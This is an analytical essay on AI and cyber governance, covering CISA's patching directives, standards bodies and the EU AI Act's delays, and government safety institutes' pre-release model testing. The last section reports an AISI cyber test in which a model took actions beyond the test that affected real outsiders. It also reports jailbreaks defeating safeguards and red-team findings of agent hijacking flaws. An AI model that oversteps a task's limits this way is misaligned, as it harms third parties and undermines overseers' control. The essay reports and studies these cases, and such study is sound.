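Information alone had not been enough to make agencies patch. OMB had required DHS to scan their public systems since October 2014, and agencies had known about those 360 flaws for at least a month. In May 2015, DHS added an order with a deadline. Manfra told Congress that the new power let DHS mandate improvements instead of suggesting them, and settled agencies' doubts about DHS's legal authority. She also thought it helped that Jeh Johnson, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, had personally delivered the directives to his fellow secretaries.

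The order also helped agency staff who already wanted to patch. A security officer could take CISA's report to the agency's leaders and ask for their support. Manfra told FCW that this chain of accountability could matter as much as any reward or penalty.

Ari Schwartz, a White House cybersecurity official when Congress wrote the 2014 law, known as FISMA, described its lack of penalties more bluntly: "No one goes to FISMA jail." Policymakers had considered financial penalties but decided they would backfire. OMB could cut an offender's budget, but an agency struggling to secure its systems would then have even less money to do it. Schwartz thought naming the laggards and calling their leaders before Congress worked better.

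The loss *L* from refusing, as used in the earlier condition, was small, perhaps an awkward meeting with a secretary or a congressional committee. But CISA's scans made it very likely that somebody would notice a refusal, and patching a public website usually takes little work. A modest penalty can be enough when refusals are visible and compliance is easy.

Orders worked less well when CISA could not check the results itself. GAO examined five directives and found that CISA had independently checked compliance for only two. For the other three, it relied on the agencies' own reports, although Manfra had said that assessments often showed such reports to be unreliable. One of the three, from September 2016, gave agencies 45 days to secure network equipment that CISA's external scans could not reach. After six months they had dealt with about half of the affected devices, and they reported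 finishing in October 2018, about two years late. Two of the 12 agencies GAO looked at closely could not show that they had done the work. The lack of scanning was not the only reason for the delay, because replacing old equipment is also harder than patching a website.

DHS also fell short of its own obligations under a directive on the government's most sensitive systems. It was required to carry out 142 in-depth assessments a year, but completed only 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019. A power to inspect is of little use without enough inspectors, and the understaffed EU AI Office risks falling short in the same way.

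### The exploited-vulnerability list

In November 2021 CISA began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* explains that a flaw qualifies only if a remedy exists. An accompanying directive gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing each flaw and required them to report their progress. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise agencies that were late. Companies can use the same list, but the directive does not oblige them to.

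Bitsight (2024), a company that scans the internet for security problems, tried to measure the list's effect. The Record reported that its data covered more than a million organisations, including companies, schools and local governments. Half of the detections of listed flaws were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. On average, organisations fixed 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Bitsight estimated that agencies covered by the directive were 63% more likely to fix listed flaws than other organisations.

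The gap between 175 and 621 days doesn't show that the list itself made firms move faster, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, which is reason enough for firms to hurry. A fairer test would compare listed flaws with unlisted ones that attackers were also exploiting. Dark Reading quotes Bitsight's finding that, among medium-severity flaws, listed and unlisted ones took almost equally long to fix. If listing had a strong effect of its own, it should appear among these flaws, which firms are least likely to rush to fix otherwise.

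*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) says CISA's orders probably influenced other organisations but finds little data to test this. It cites research in which software vendors fixed flaws sooner when an authoritative public body had disclosed them. But CISA officials themselves cited Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

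CISA combined the list with its scanning rules in a new directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June 2026. One reason it gave was that attackers may use AI to exploit a flaw sooner after a patch appears (CISA, 2026). The directive sorts flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. If a flaw meets all four, an agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies can fix less urgent flaws later, in some cases at the next system upgrade.

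At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws needed fixing in three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies were given 180 days to prepare, until 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how they perform under the new deadlines.

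The directive will affect some companies through their government business. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that the directive does not apply to contractors, but that agencies must review their contracts with those that run or support agency systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory from the same December date.

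### Winning over election officials

CISA's best-known voluntary programme, on election security, began with state officials who did not want its help. In August 2016, after hackers had targeted state voter registration systems, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson offered state officials federal assistance and raised the idea of designating election systems as critical infrastructure. States run American elections, and several officials saw the proposal as a first step towards a federal takeover. Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, was among the most outspoken. Johnson made the designation anyway in January 2017, and the National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution opposing it the next month.

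The designation gave election offices priority for federal help but gave DHS no power to direct them. DHS then tried to make this help useful by offering free scans and security assessments. In 2018 it also funded a membership centre, run by a non-profit organisation, that sent election offices warnings about threats. Officials could accept a scan without giving up any control, and DHS could not use the results to punish their offices.

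Krebs (2019), in *CISA Fiscal Year 2020 President's Budget*, told Congress that by the 2018 midterm elections the centre was sharing alerts with all 50 states, more than 1,400 local and territorial election offices, and 12 election vendors. Officials from 44 states and the District of Columbia had also joined a three-day exercise that simulated an attack. DHS achieved this turnaround in two years without ordering anyone to join.

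Take-up was much lower below state level. The United States has roughly 10,000 local election jurisdictions, so 1,400 is about one in seven. All these figures measure participation, not whether offices acted on the alerts they received. Free scans could find obsolete machines but didn't pay to replace them, and Krebs told Congress that state and local governments had a "significant technology deficit" that would take continual investment to fix.

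### Free help and pledges for companies

CISA offers companies similar services. According to budget papers reported by MeriTalk, 85% of infrastructure operators said they had carried out at least one recommendation after a CISA assessment. The figure is encouraging, but it is self-reported and would include an operator that carried out only one recommendation out of twenty.

Enrolment in CISA's free vulnerability scanning rose by 201% in two years, and by 300% in the communications sector, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). It also reported that the average number of known exploited flaws on participants' networks had fallen by almost 20% since October 2022. MeriTalk reported that participants had halved the time they took to fix the critical ones.

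However, growth in membership can also change an average. Suppose 100 organisations have 10 listed flaws each, and 200 new members join with 7 each. The average drops from 10 to 8, a fall of 20%, even though nobody has fixed a flaw. The faster repair times are better evidence that members changed their behaviour, but newcomers with well-run networks would improve those too. To separate the two effects, CISA would need to follow the same organisations from the day they joined.

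In 2021 CISA set up the more ambitious Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings technology companies and government agencies together to share information and plan their response to attacks. A 2024 report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that bureaucratic problems risked confusing participants and were hampering information sharing (reported in Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*).

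CISA's older automated system for exchanging threat data also had trouble. The Washington Times (2024) reported on a review by the DHS inspector general in which another, unnamed agency had raised concerns about the programme. In a later review, the inspector general recommended only that CISA decide whether to keep the system going after September 2025. The system is separate from the Collaborative, but both depend on participants finding the exchange worthwhile.

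In May 2024 CISA moved from sharing information to asking companies for commitments. Through its Secure by Design pledge, it asked software makers to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and fewer default passwords. Sixty-eight companies signed at the launch, and the number later passed 250. The pledge had no legal force, and each company chose how to measure and publish its progress, so the results can't be combined into a common score.

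Some signatories had also made the same promises before signing. Amazon Web Services, for instance, announced in October 2023, seven months before it signed, that it would start requiring multi-factor authentication for its most privileged accounts. Little of that change can be attributed to the pledge. The pledge may have had more effect on smaller companies with no such plans, but this is hard to establish because signatories chose their own measures.

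### Whether weakness earns candour

CISA's leaders saw some advantage in their lack of power over companies. Krebs called the agency's approach "fundamentally one of partnerships and empowerment", and Jen Easterly, who led it from 2021 to 2025, often stressed that CISA was a partner and not a regulator. They argued that a company that has just discovered a break-in takes less of a risk by calling CISA than by calling a regulator, which could use what the company reports as evidence for a fine. The company may also get expert help, and CISA hears about the attack early enough to warn others.

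This is plausible, and the election programme gives it some support, since officials who had feared federal control accepted help that came without it. But a company can also choose not to contact CISA. Colonial Pipeline did not do so in May 2021, when criminals attacked it and it shut down a major fuel supply line. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told senators that the FBI had brought his agency in, and that he did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA otherwise. The Transportation Security Administration, which does have power over pipelines, soon issued mandatory security rules. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA.

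The firms that most need CISA's help are also less likely to be candid with it. A company with a good security team can understand CISA's advice, act on it and look competent when it shares what it knows, while one that has neglected its network has more to hide and fewer staff to deal with the agency. A voluntary programme can therefore have excellent relations with its members and still miss the firms most likely to cause a disaster.

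Honesty matters less where an outsider can measure the problem directly. CISA could scan federal agencies' public websites, so it didn't need the agencies to be honest about them. It did need them to be honest about equipment deep inside their networks, and some agencies sent reports they could not back up. An unreleased AI model is more like that equipment, because a safety institute sees only what the developer shows it. The institute therefore has more reason than CISA to value trust, but it is less able to tell whether the developer deserves it.

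### The cuts since 2025

CISA lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. The two officials who had led its Secure by Design work resigned in April. Early that year the agency also suspended its election-security work and stopped funding the membership centre for election offices. The Trump administration accused CISA of straying into policing speech about elections, a dispute that dated back to 2020, when Trump dismissed Krebs for publicly defending the security of that year's vote. Federal funding for a similar centre serving state and local governments ended in September, and that centre began to rely on paid membership.

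The states that had taken two years to win over thus lost much of the service that had persuaded them. Large states can buy scans and threat alerts elsewhere, but small counties with no security staff, which benefited most from the free help, probably can't.

CISA's directives fared better. In June 2026, with an acting director and far fewer staff, CISA issued a directive that set a three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws, and every federal civilian agency had to start preparing to meet it. CISA will need enough staff to run the scans and follow up with late agencies, so the cuts may weaken the directives too. But agencies must still obey a directive when CISA is short of money, while election offices have no reason to stay in a programme that no longer offers them anything.

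## Standards bodies and how voluntary standards become binding

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. NIST, which writes many of the American ones, has even less power than CISA because it cannot give orders to federal agencies or companies. Yet in 2017 the president ordered every federal agency to use one of NIST's voluntary documents, and several states have since given companies a legal advantage for following it.

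### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies. A typical ISO standard takes about three years:

1. A member proposes a standard. The committee's members vote on whether to start, and at least four or five of them must supply experts.
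2. The experts write a draft, and the committee revises it until it reaches consensus. This does not mean unanimity, only that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text.
3. National bodies vote and send comments. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies.

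Membership fees and sales fund the two organisations, but employers cover the experts' costs. A large company can afford to keep people on several committees for years, while a university or charity has to find the money for each trip.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that computers use to communicate online, has no formal members. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and participants speak for themselves, although their employers usually pay for their time. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. The chair judges whether the group has dealt with every serious objection, regardless of how many people raised it. The IETF gives its highest grade only to protocols that are widely used and have at least two independent implementations that work together.

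NIST is a government agency funded by Congress. Its staff hold workshops, publish drafts and read the comments, but they decide the final text themselves. NIST can therefore finish much sooner than an international committee. It also answers to whoever is president.

### How a document gains force

Companies adopt some standards without being legally required to, because their products wouldn't work otherwise. A browser that ignored the IETF's protocols, for example, couldn't load web pages. But this incentive is weak when the old method still works. The IETF published a new internet addressing system, IPv6, in the 1990s because the old one was running out of addresses. Networks found ways to stretch the old supply, and three decades later only about half of Google's users connect through IPv6. The incentive is even weaker for AI safety standards, because an unsafe chatbot connects to other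 software just as well as a safe one.

Buyers and insurers can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary standard. Fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they wanted someone to test electrical products before they insured the buildings that used them. Payment card companies require shops that accept cards to follow a common security standard, and a shop that refuses can lose the right to accept them. Governments can also write standards into their own contracts.

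Courts use standards more loosely. If a customer sues a company for negligence, a judge may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following common industry practice is also helpful evidence, but not a sure defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few other owners supplied them.

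Legislators can go furthest in making a standard binding, by citing it in a law. American states have long done this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. Legislators know what they are adopting if the law cites a particular edition, but if it cites the latest version, the standards body can change the legal requirements without another vote by the legislature.

### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

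In 2012 the US Senate twice blocked a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, after business groups opposed it. On 12 February 2013 Barack Obama instead issued an executive order that gave NIST a year to write a voluntary framework with industry and required regulators to compare their existing rules with it. Companies had good reason to take part, since they might otherwise have faced rules they had not helped write.

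NIST held five workshops around the country, drew contributions from about 3,000 people and organisations, and published the framework exactly a year after the order. It saved time by writing few new technical rules. The framework divides security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and then into 98 desired outcomes, such as having an inventory of every device. For each outcome, it lists existing standards, including ISO's, that explain how to achieve it. The framework sets no pass mark. A company describes which outcomes it achieves now, chooses the ones it wants to achieve, and plans how to close the gap.

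The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of American organisations used the framework in 2015. In a 2016 survey of 338 American security professionals for the security company Tenable, 29% said that their organisation used it, and 84% said that it used some security framework. This was impressive uptake for a voluntary document only two years old, though "using" it could mean anything from conducting a full review to borrowing its vocabulary. GAO reported in 2022 that federal agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

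On 11 May 2017 Donald Trump ordered every agency head to use NIST's cybersecurity framework and to send a risk report to DHS and OMB within 90 days. The order made the framework mandatory for federal agencies without changing its text. Private companies could still ignore it.

A year later OMB and DHS judged the cybersecurity programmes of 71 of 96 agencies to be "at risk" or "high risk". Agencies could hardly replace decades of old equipment in a year, so this doesn't prove that the framework failed. But an agency can use the framework as ordered, describe its weaknesses candidly and still be badly protected. CISA's patching directives left less room for this, because they set deadlines and CISA could itself scan for the flaws.

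### The AI framework and its legal defences

NIST, which also houses CAISI, then applied the same method to AI. At Congress's request, it published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that use the framework govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, and again decide for themselves how much risk to accept. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI with about 200 suggested actions.

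It is hard to say how many companies use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because NIST doesn't certify users or ask them to register. Some companies have publicly promised to use it, including Microsoft, which committed in July 2023 to implementing it broadly. Such promises show that the framework has become a common point of reference, but not that anyone has delayed or redesigned a product because of it.

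The AI framework has also had less steady support from presidents than the cybersecurity one. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI told officials to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, his AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

State legislatures offered another way to give a voluntary standard force. Ohio set the pattern in 2018 with a cybersecurity law that gives companies sued over a data breach a defence if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Such a law means a company has more to lose if it doesn't follow the standard, but only if it expects to be sued.

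Colorado's AI Act of 2024 did something similar for AI, and it looked like the best chance of making NIST's AI framework hard to ignore. The Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take "reasonable care". According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies could demonstrate that care by keeping a risk management programme consistent with the framework.

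The Act never took effect. Colorado first postponed it to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal on 14 May. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law focuses on telling consumers about automated decisions. It drops the duty of care, the compulsory risk programme and the legal defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The defences mainly protected companies against claims under the duty of care, so losing them matters less now that the duty is gone too.

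Federal pressure probably sped up Colorado's repeal of its AI Act, but the state had already begun to reconsider the law. In October 2025, Polis appointed a working group to rewrite it. Two months later, Trump singled out the law in an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the repeal as probably a response to federal pressure, and LexBlog reports that the order and the xAI case sped up the final negotiations.

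A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 provides a narrower defence. A company can use it if the company finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI document or another recognised framework. California's law on frontier developers, in force since the same day, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it doesn't name a standard they have to meet.

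All of these laws reward companies for following a process, so a company can document every risk it has mapped and still release a model that helps an amateur attack a hospital. NIST has also begun to measure results. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the agency's new AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Companies will find it much harder to earn a good grade through paperwork, but a grade will have consequences only if a buyer, a court or a legislature attaches them.

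### Europe's harmonised standards

European law relies on standards bodies more heavily than American law does. Since 1985, EU product laws have typically set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards organisations. For the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement, that job went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

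The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, and the committee drafts it. The draft then goes to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country with a stake in the draft can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

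That citation creates a "presumption of conformity": a company that follows the standard counts as complying with the legal requirements it covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but Smith points out that this is more complex and costly. Few companies will choose it if they can avoid it. In a 2016 Irish construction case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so a private committee is in effect writing part of the AI Act.

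People have fought over who sits on that committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies were writing the rules for their own products. The group identified 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented corporate or consultancy interests (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). The Commission cites the committee's own questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

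The two counts are hard to reconcile. Some of the "independents" may be consultants whom the campaigners counted on industry's side. The campaigners' count also covers only 143 members, fewer than half of the 300 or more experts that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) attributes to the committee. The Commission says it holds no official figures and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy.

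The number of seats is a crude measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. The EU gives it and the groups representing consumers, trade unions and environmentalists a combined total of roughly €4 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. But the Commission accepts that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to participate. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, also complain of unequal influence on the committees and worry that the standards will keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so industry is divided on this.

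The Commission replies that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This reply has some merit. In a presentation titled *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who leads the JTC 21 working group on data, asked for more experts and for help with measures of bias. Firms that can spare staff will fill the seats when volunteers are scarce.

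The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the campaigners' complaint on 25 November without finding maladministration by the Commission, but she still asked for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Late standards

The standards bodies were supposed to finish by August 2025, a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. Smith blames the delay on the number and complexity of the standards, the difficulty of getting a very large and diverse committee to agree, and the novelty of the task. In some areas there was no established good practice to write down.

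The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023, unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, although adopting an international standard might have saved time. Its reasons were that the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and that their management systems have different aims. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, so a company could manage risk very well in that sense and still neglect the harm to people that the Act is concerned with.

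In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC dropped some of their usual procedure to save time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before showing them to the working groups. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, it would also skip the final vote, and any comments would have to wait for the next edition.

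This was a real sacrifice, because consensus makes people likely to adopt a standard. Engineers who have spent two years arguing over a text will defend it inside their own companies, and will usually have removed requirements that nobody can meet. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework owed much of its early success to those 3,000 contributors. But companies also found it easy to accept because each could set its own target, so its popularity partly reflects how little it required.

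The argument for consensus is also strongest when companies have no other reason to follow a standard. European companies have a legal reason to follow a harmonised standard even if they dislike it. Consensus is still valuable there because it helps keep the standard workable, but the EU has less need to weaken the text to win companies' cooperation.

The first of the AI Act standards, EN 18286, finally appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures, records and responsibilities a company needs when it develops high-risk AI. The AI Act itself requires such a system, so the committee did not choose the subject. But following EN 18286 does not show that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards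 also includes reproducible tests and requirements on the product itself, which are probably harder to agree on than company procedures.

### Why the high-risk rules were postponed

The EU has delayed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it has delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as the two main reasons that standards, specifications and guidance were late, and that the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not in place on time.

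The missing standards were clearly a real reason to delay the rules. Kilian and colleagues estimate that companies need at least 12 months to implement them. Under the original timetable, companies would have had about three weeks between the adoption of EN 18286 and the start of the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026, so the presumption of conformity would have begun ten weeks after the rules took effect.

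The European Commission's original proposal also made standards central by linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission decided that companies had adequate tools. That would have given a slow committee considerable power over when the law began. The final regulation uses fixed dates instead.

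But a postponement was avoidable even though the standards were late. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had yet to name an enforcement body.

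Companies also lobbied for relief. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, in which business groups accounted for 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 and NGOs for 16%. These figures measure access and don't establish whose arguments decided the matter.

Other EU laws have run into the same trouble. Smith describes how radio equipment manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments while they waited for cybersecurity standards. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission proposed giving the standards bodies two more months under the Cyber Resilience Act. The amendment changes the request to the standards bodies, not the dates in the law. Legislators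 can therefore keep a law's deadline when standards are late, although a two-month delay is a far smaller problem than a year's delay.

The delay would probably have been shorter if the standards had been on time, but their lateness was not enough to cause it alone. If the standards had been ready in August 2025, companies would have had their 12 months, and the strongest argument for postponement would have disappeared. Some countries would still have lacked an enforcement body, which might have justified a shorter delay or a gentle start to enforcement.

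The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the rules generally don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they begin, unless its design changes significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to launch risky products before the rules apply. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely.

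## AI safety institutes and access to models before release

Outside researchers usually first get access to a new AI model when the public does. An AI safety institute may get access earlier, while the developer can still change the model, but only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, the UK's institute, the best funded in the world, lost early access for several weeks because another government asked developers to withhold it.

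The UK set up its institute, now called AISI, around the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The United States announced its own institute the same week. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Nearly all of the institute's record dates from before the latest change.

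### From agreement to release

Testing starts with a written agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI had renegotiated earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions, so the terms depend on the administration as well as the companies.

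The developer then gives the testers access, usually through a remote connection rather than a copy of the model. It often supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can see what the model can do. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a hospital's network, the person asking can't tell whether it could have helped.

The developer also decides how long testers get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Like those testers, the institutes have no power to delay a launch. When the US and UK institutes published their first joint results in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they warned that their time and resources had been limited. Finding no serious flaw in a few days of testing is weak evidence that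 a model has none.

Most of the tests measure abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. In a typical cyber test, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. Testers compare the result with those of earlier models, because a score is hard to interpret on its own. In December 2024, the two institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of a set of public cyber challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Other tests measure how well the safeguards hold up when experts try to get around them.

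The testers send their findings to the developer, who can fix a flaw and ask them to test again, or release the model anyway. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests, the American team found that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, routinely worked. The institutes published this finding four weeks after the model's release. The decision to release was Anthropic's alone, and it may well have been right, since the company had judged the model too weak to need stronger protection and other companies' models had the same problem.

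### What the testers learn

An institute that has a model both with and without its safeguards can work out how much depends on them. Suppose the unprotected version can complete a dangerous task, and the safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to make the public version do it. The institute would know that only the safeguards prevent the public version from completing the task. An outsider who tries ten times will probably see ten refusals (0.99¹⁰ is about 90%) and may conclude that the model is harmless, but an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, because attackers learn from their failures and developers can ban their accounts.

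Government testers can also use secret information. According to NIST's announcement, the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across government can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes. A university chemist can judge whether a model's answer sounds plausible, but a weapons expert with a security clearance may know whether it would work.

Another advantage of official testing is that the questions can stay private. Developers train their models on huge amounts of public text, so a model may do well on a published test because it has already seen the answers. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI, but withheld the data from developers. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. A typical model answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered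 about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

CAISI chose the subject, and Scale supplied capacity that the small government office lacked. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government brought expertise on risk and "convening power" to the partnership. But Scale is not a disinterested partner, because Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought nearly half of the company in 2025.

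Testing models without safeguards is itself risky. In August 2026, AISI reported that a model had harmed outsiders during one of its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

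The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. AISI deserves some credit for publishing the failure, but the incident weakens the case for giving stripped-down models to every government that wants one, because a less experienced institute might have noticed the problem later or not at all.

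### The UK and US institutes compared

AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. The article put CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, which would mean a little under $90 million for AISI. Congress had provided $10 million of CAISI's funds, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

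Both institutes have people who know the companies well. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also worked there. AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, but it has a direct route to the head of government because Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI is part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department, so its director has at least two layers of officials between him and the president.

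| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | Almost six times CAISI's, according to Transformer | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | A small team with strong technical skills |
| Place in government | Directorate of the science and technology department | Office within NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Access to models | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
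| Publication | Research, testing tools and an account of its own accident | Model assessments, until the administration stopped them in June 2026 |
| Influence | Feeds into other agencies' work; a senior official advises the prime minister | Small part in the 2026 decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is a lot for an office of its size. But the total seems to include tests done after release, and it doesn't measure whether the evaluations changed what developers did.

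Transformer also reported that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's document for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. If so, AISI's work was more visible to anyone deciding whether to trust those models. But CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the documents leave out. Developers choose what to include, and CAISI may not be able to disclose what it learns in classified tests.

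### Repairs after testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described safeguards that they changed after the institutes tested them. In September 2025, OpenAI described the testing of its protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had given AISI unreleased prototypes of those protections, a version of the model that would not refuse requests, and its internal rules on what to block. AISI's testers sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the software that monitors conversations.

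In the same account, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, until CAISI's testers showed how to exploit them. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so CAISI's testing has also led a developer to change its product.

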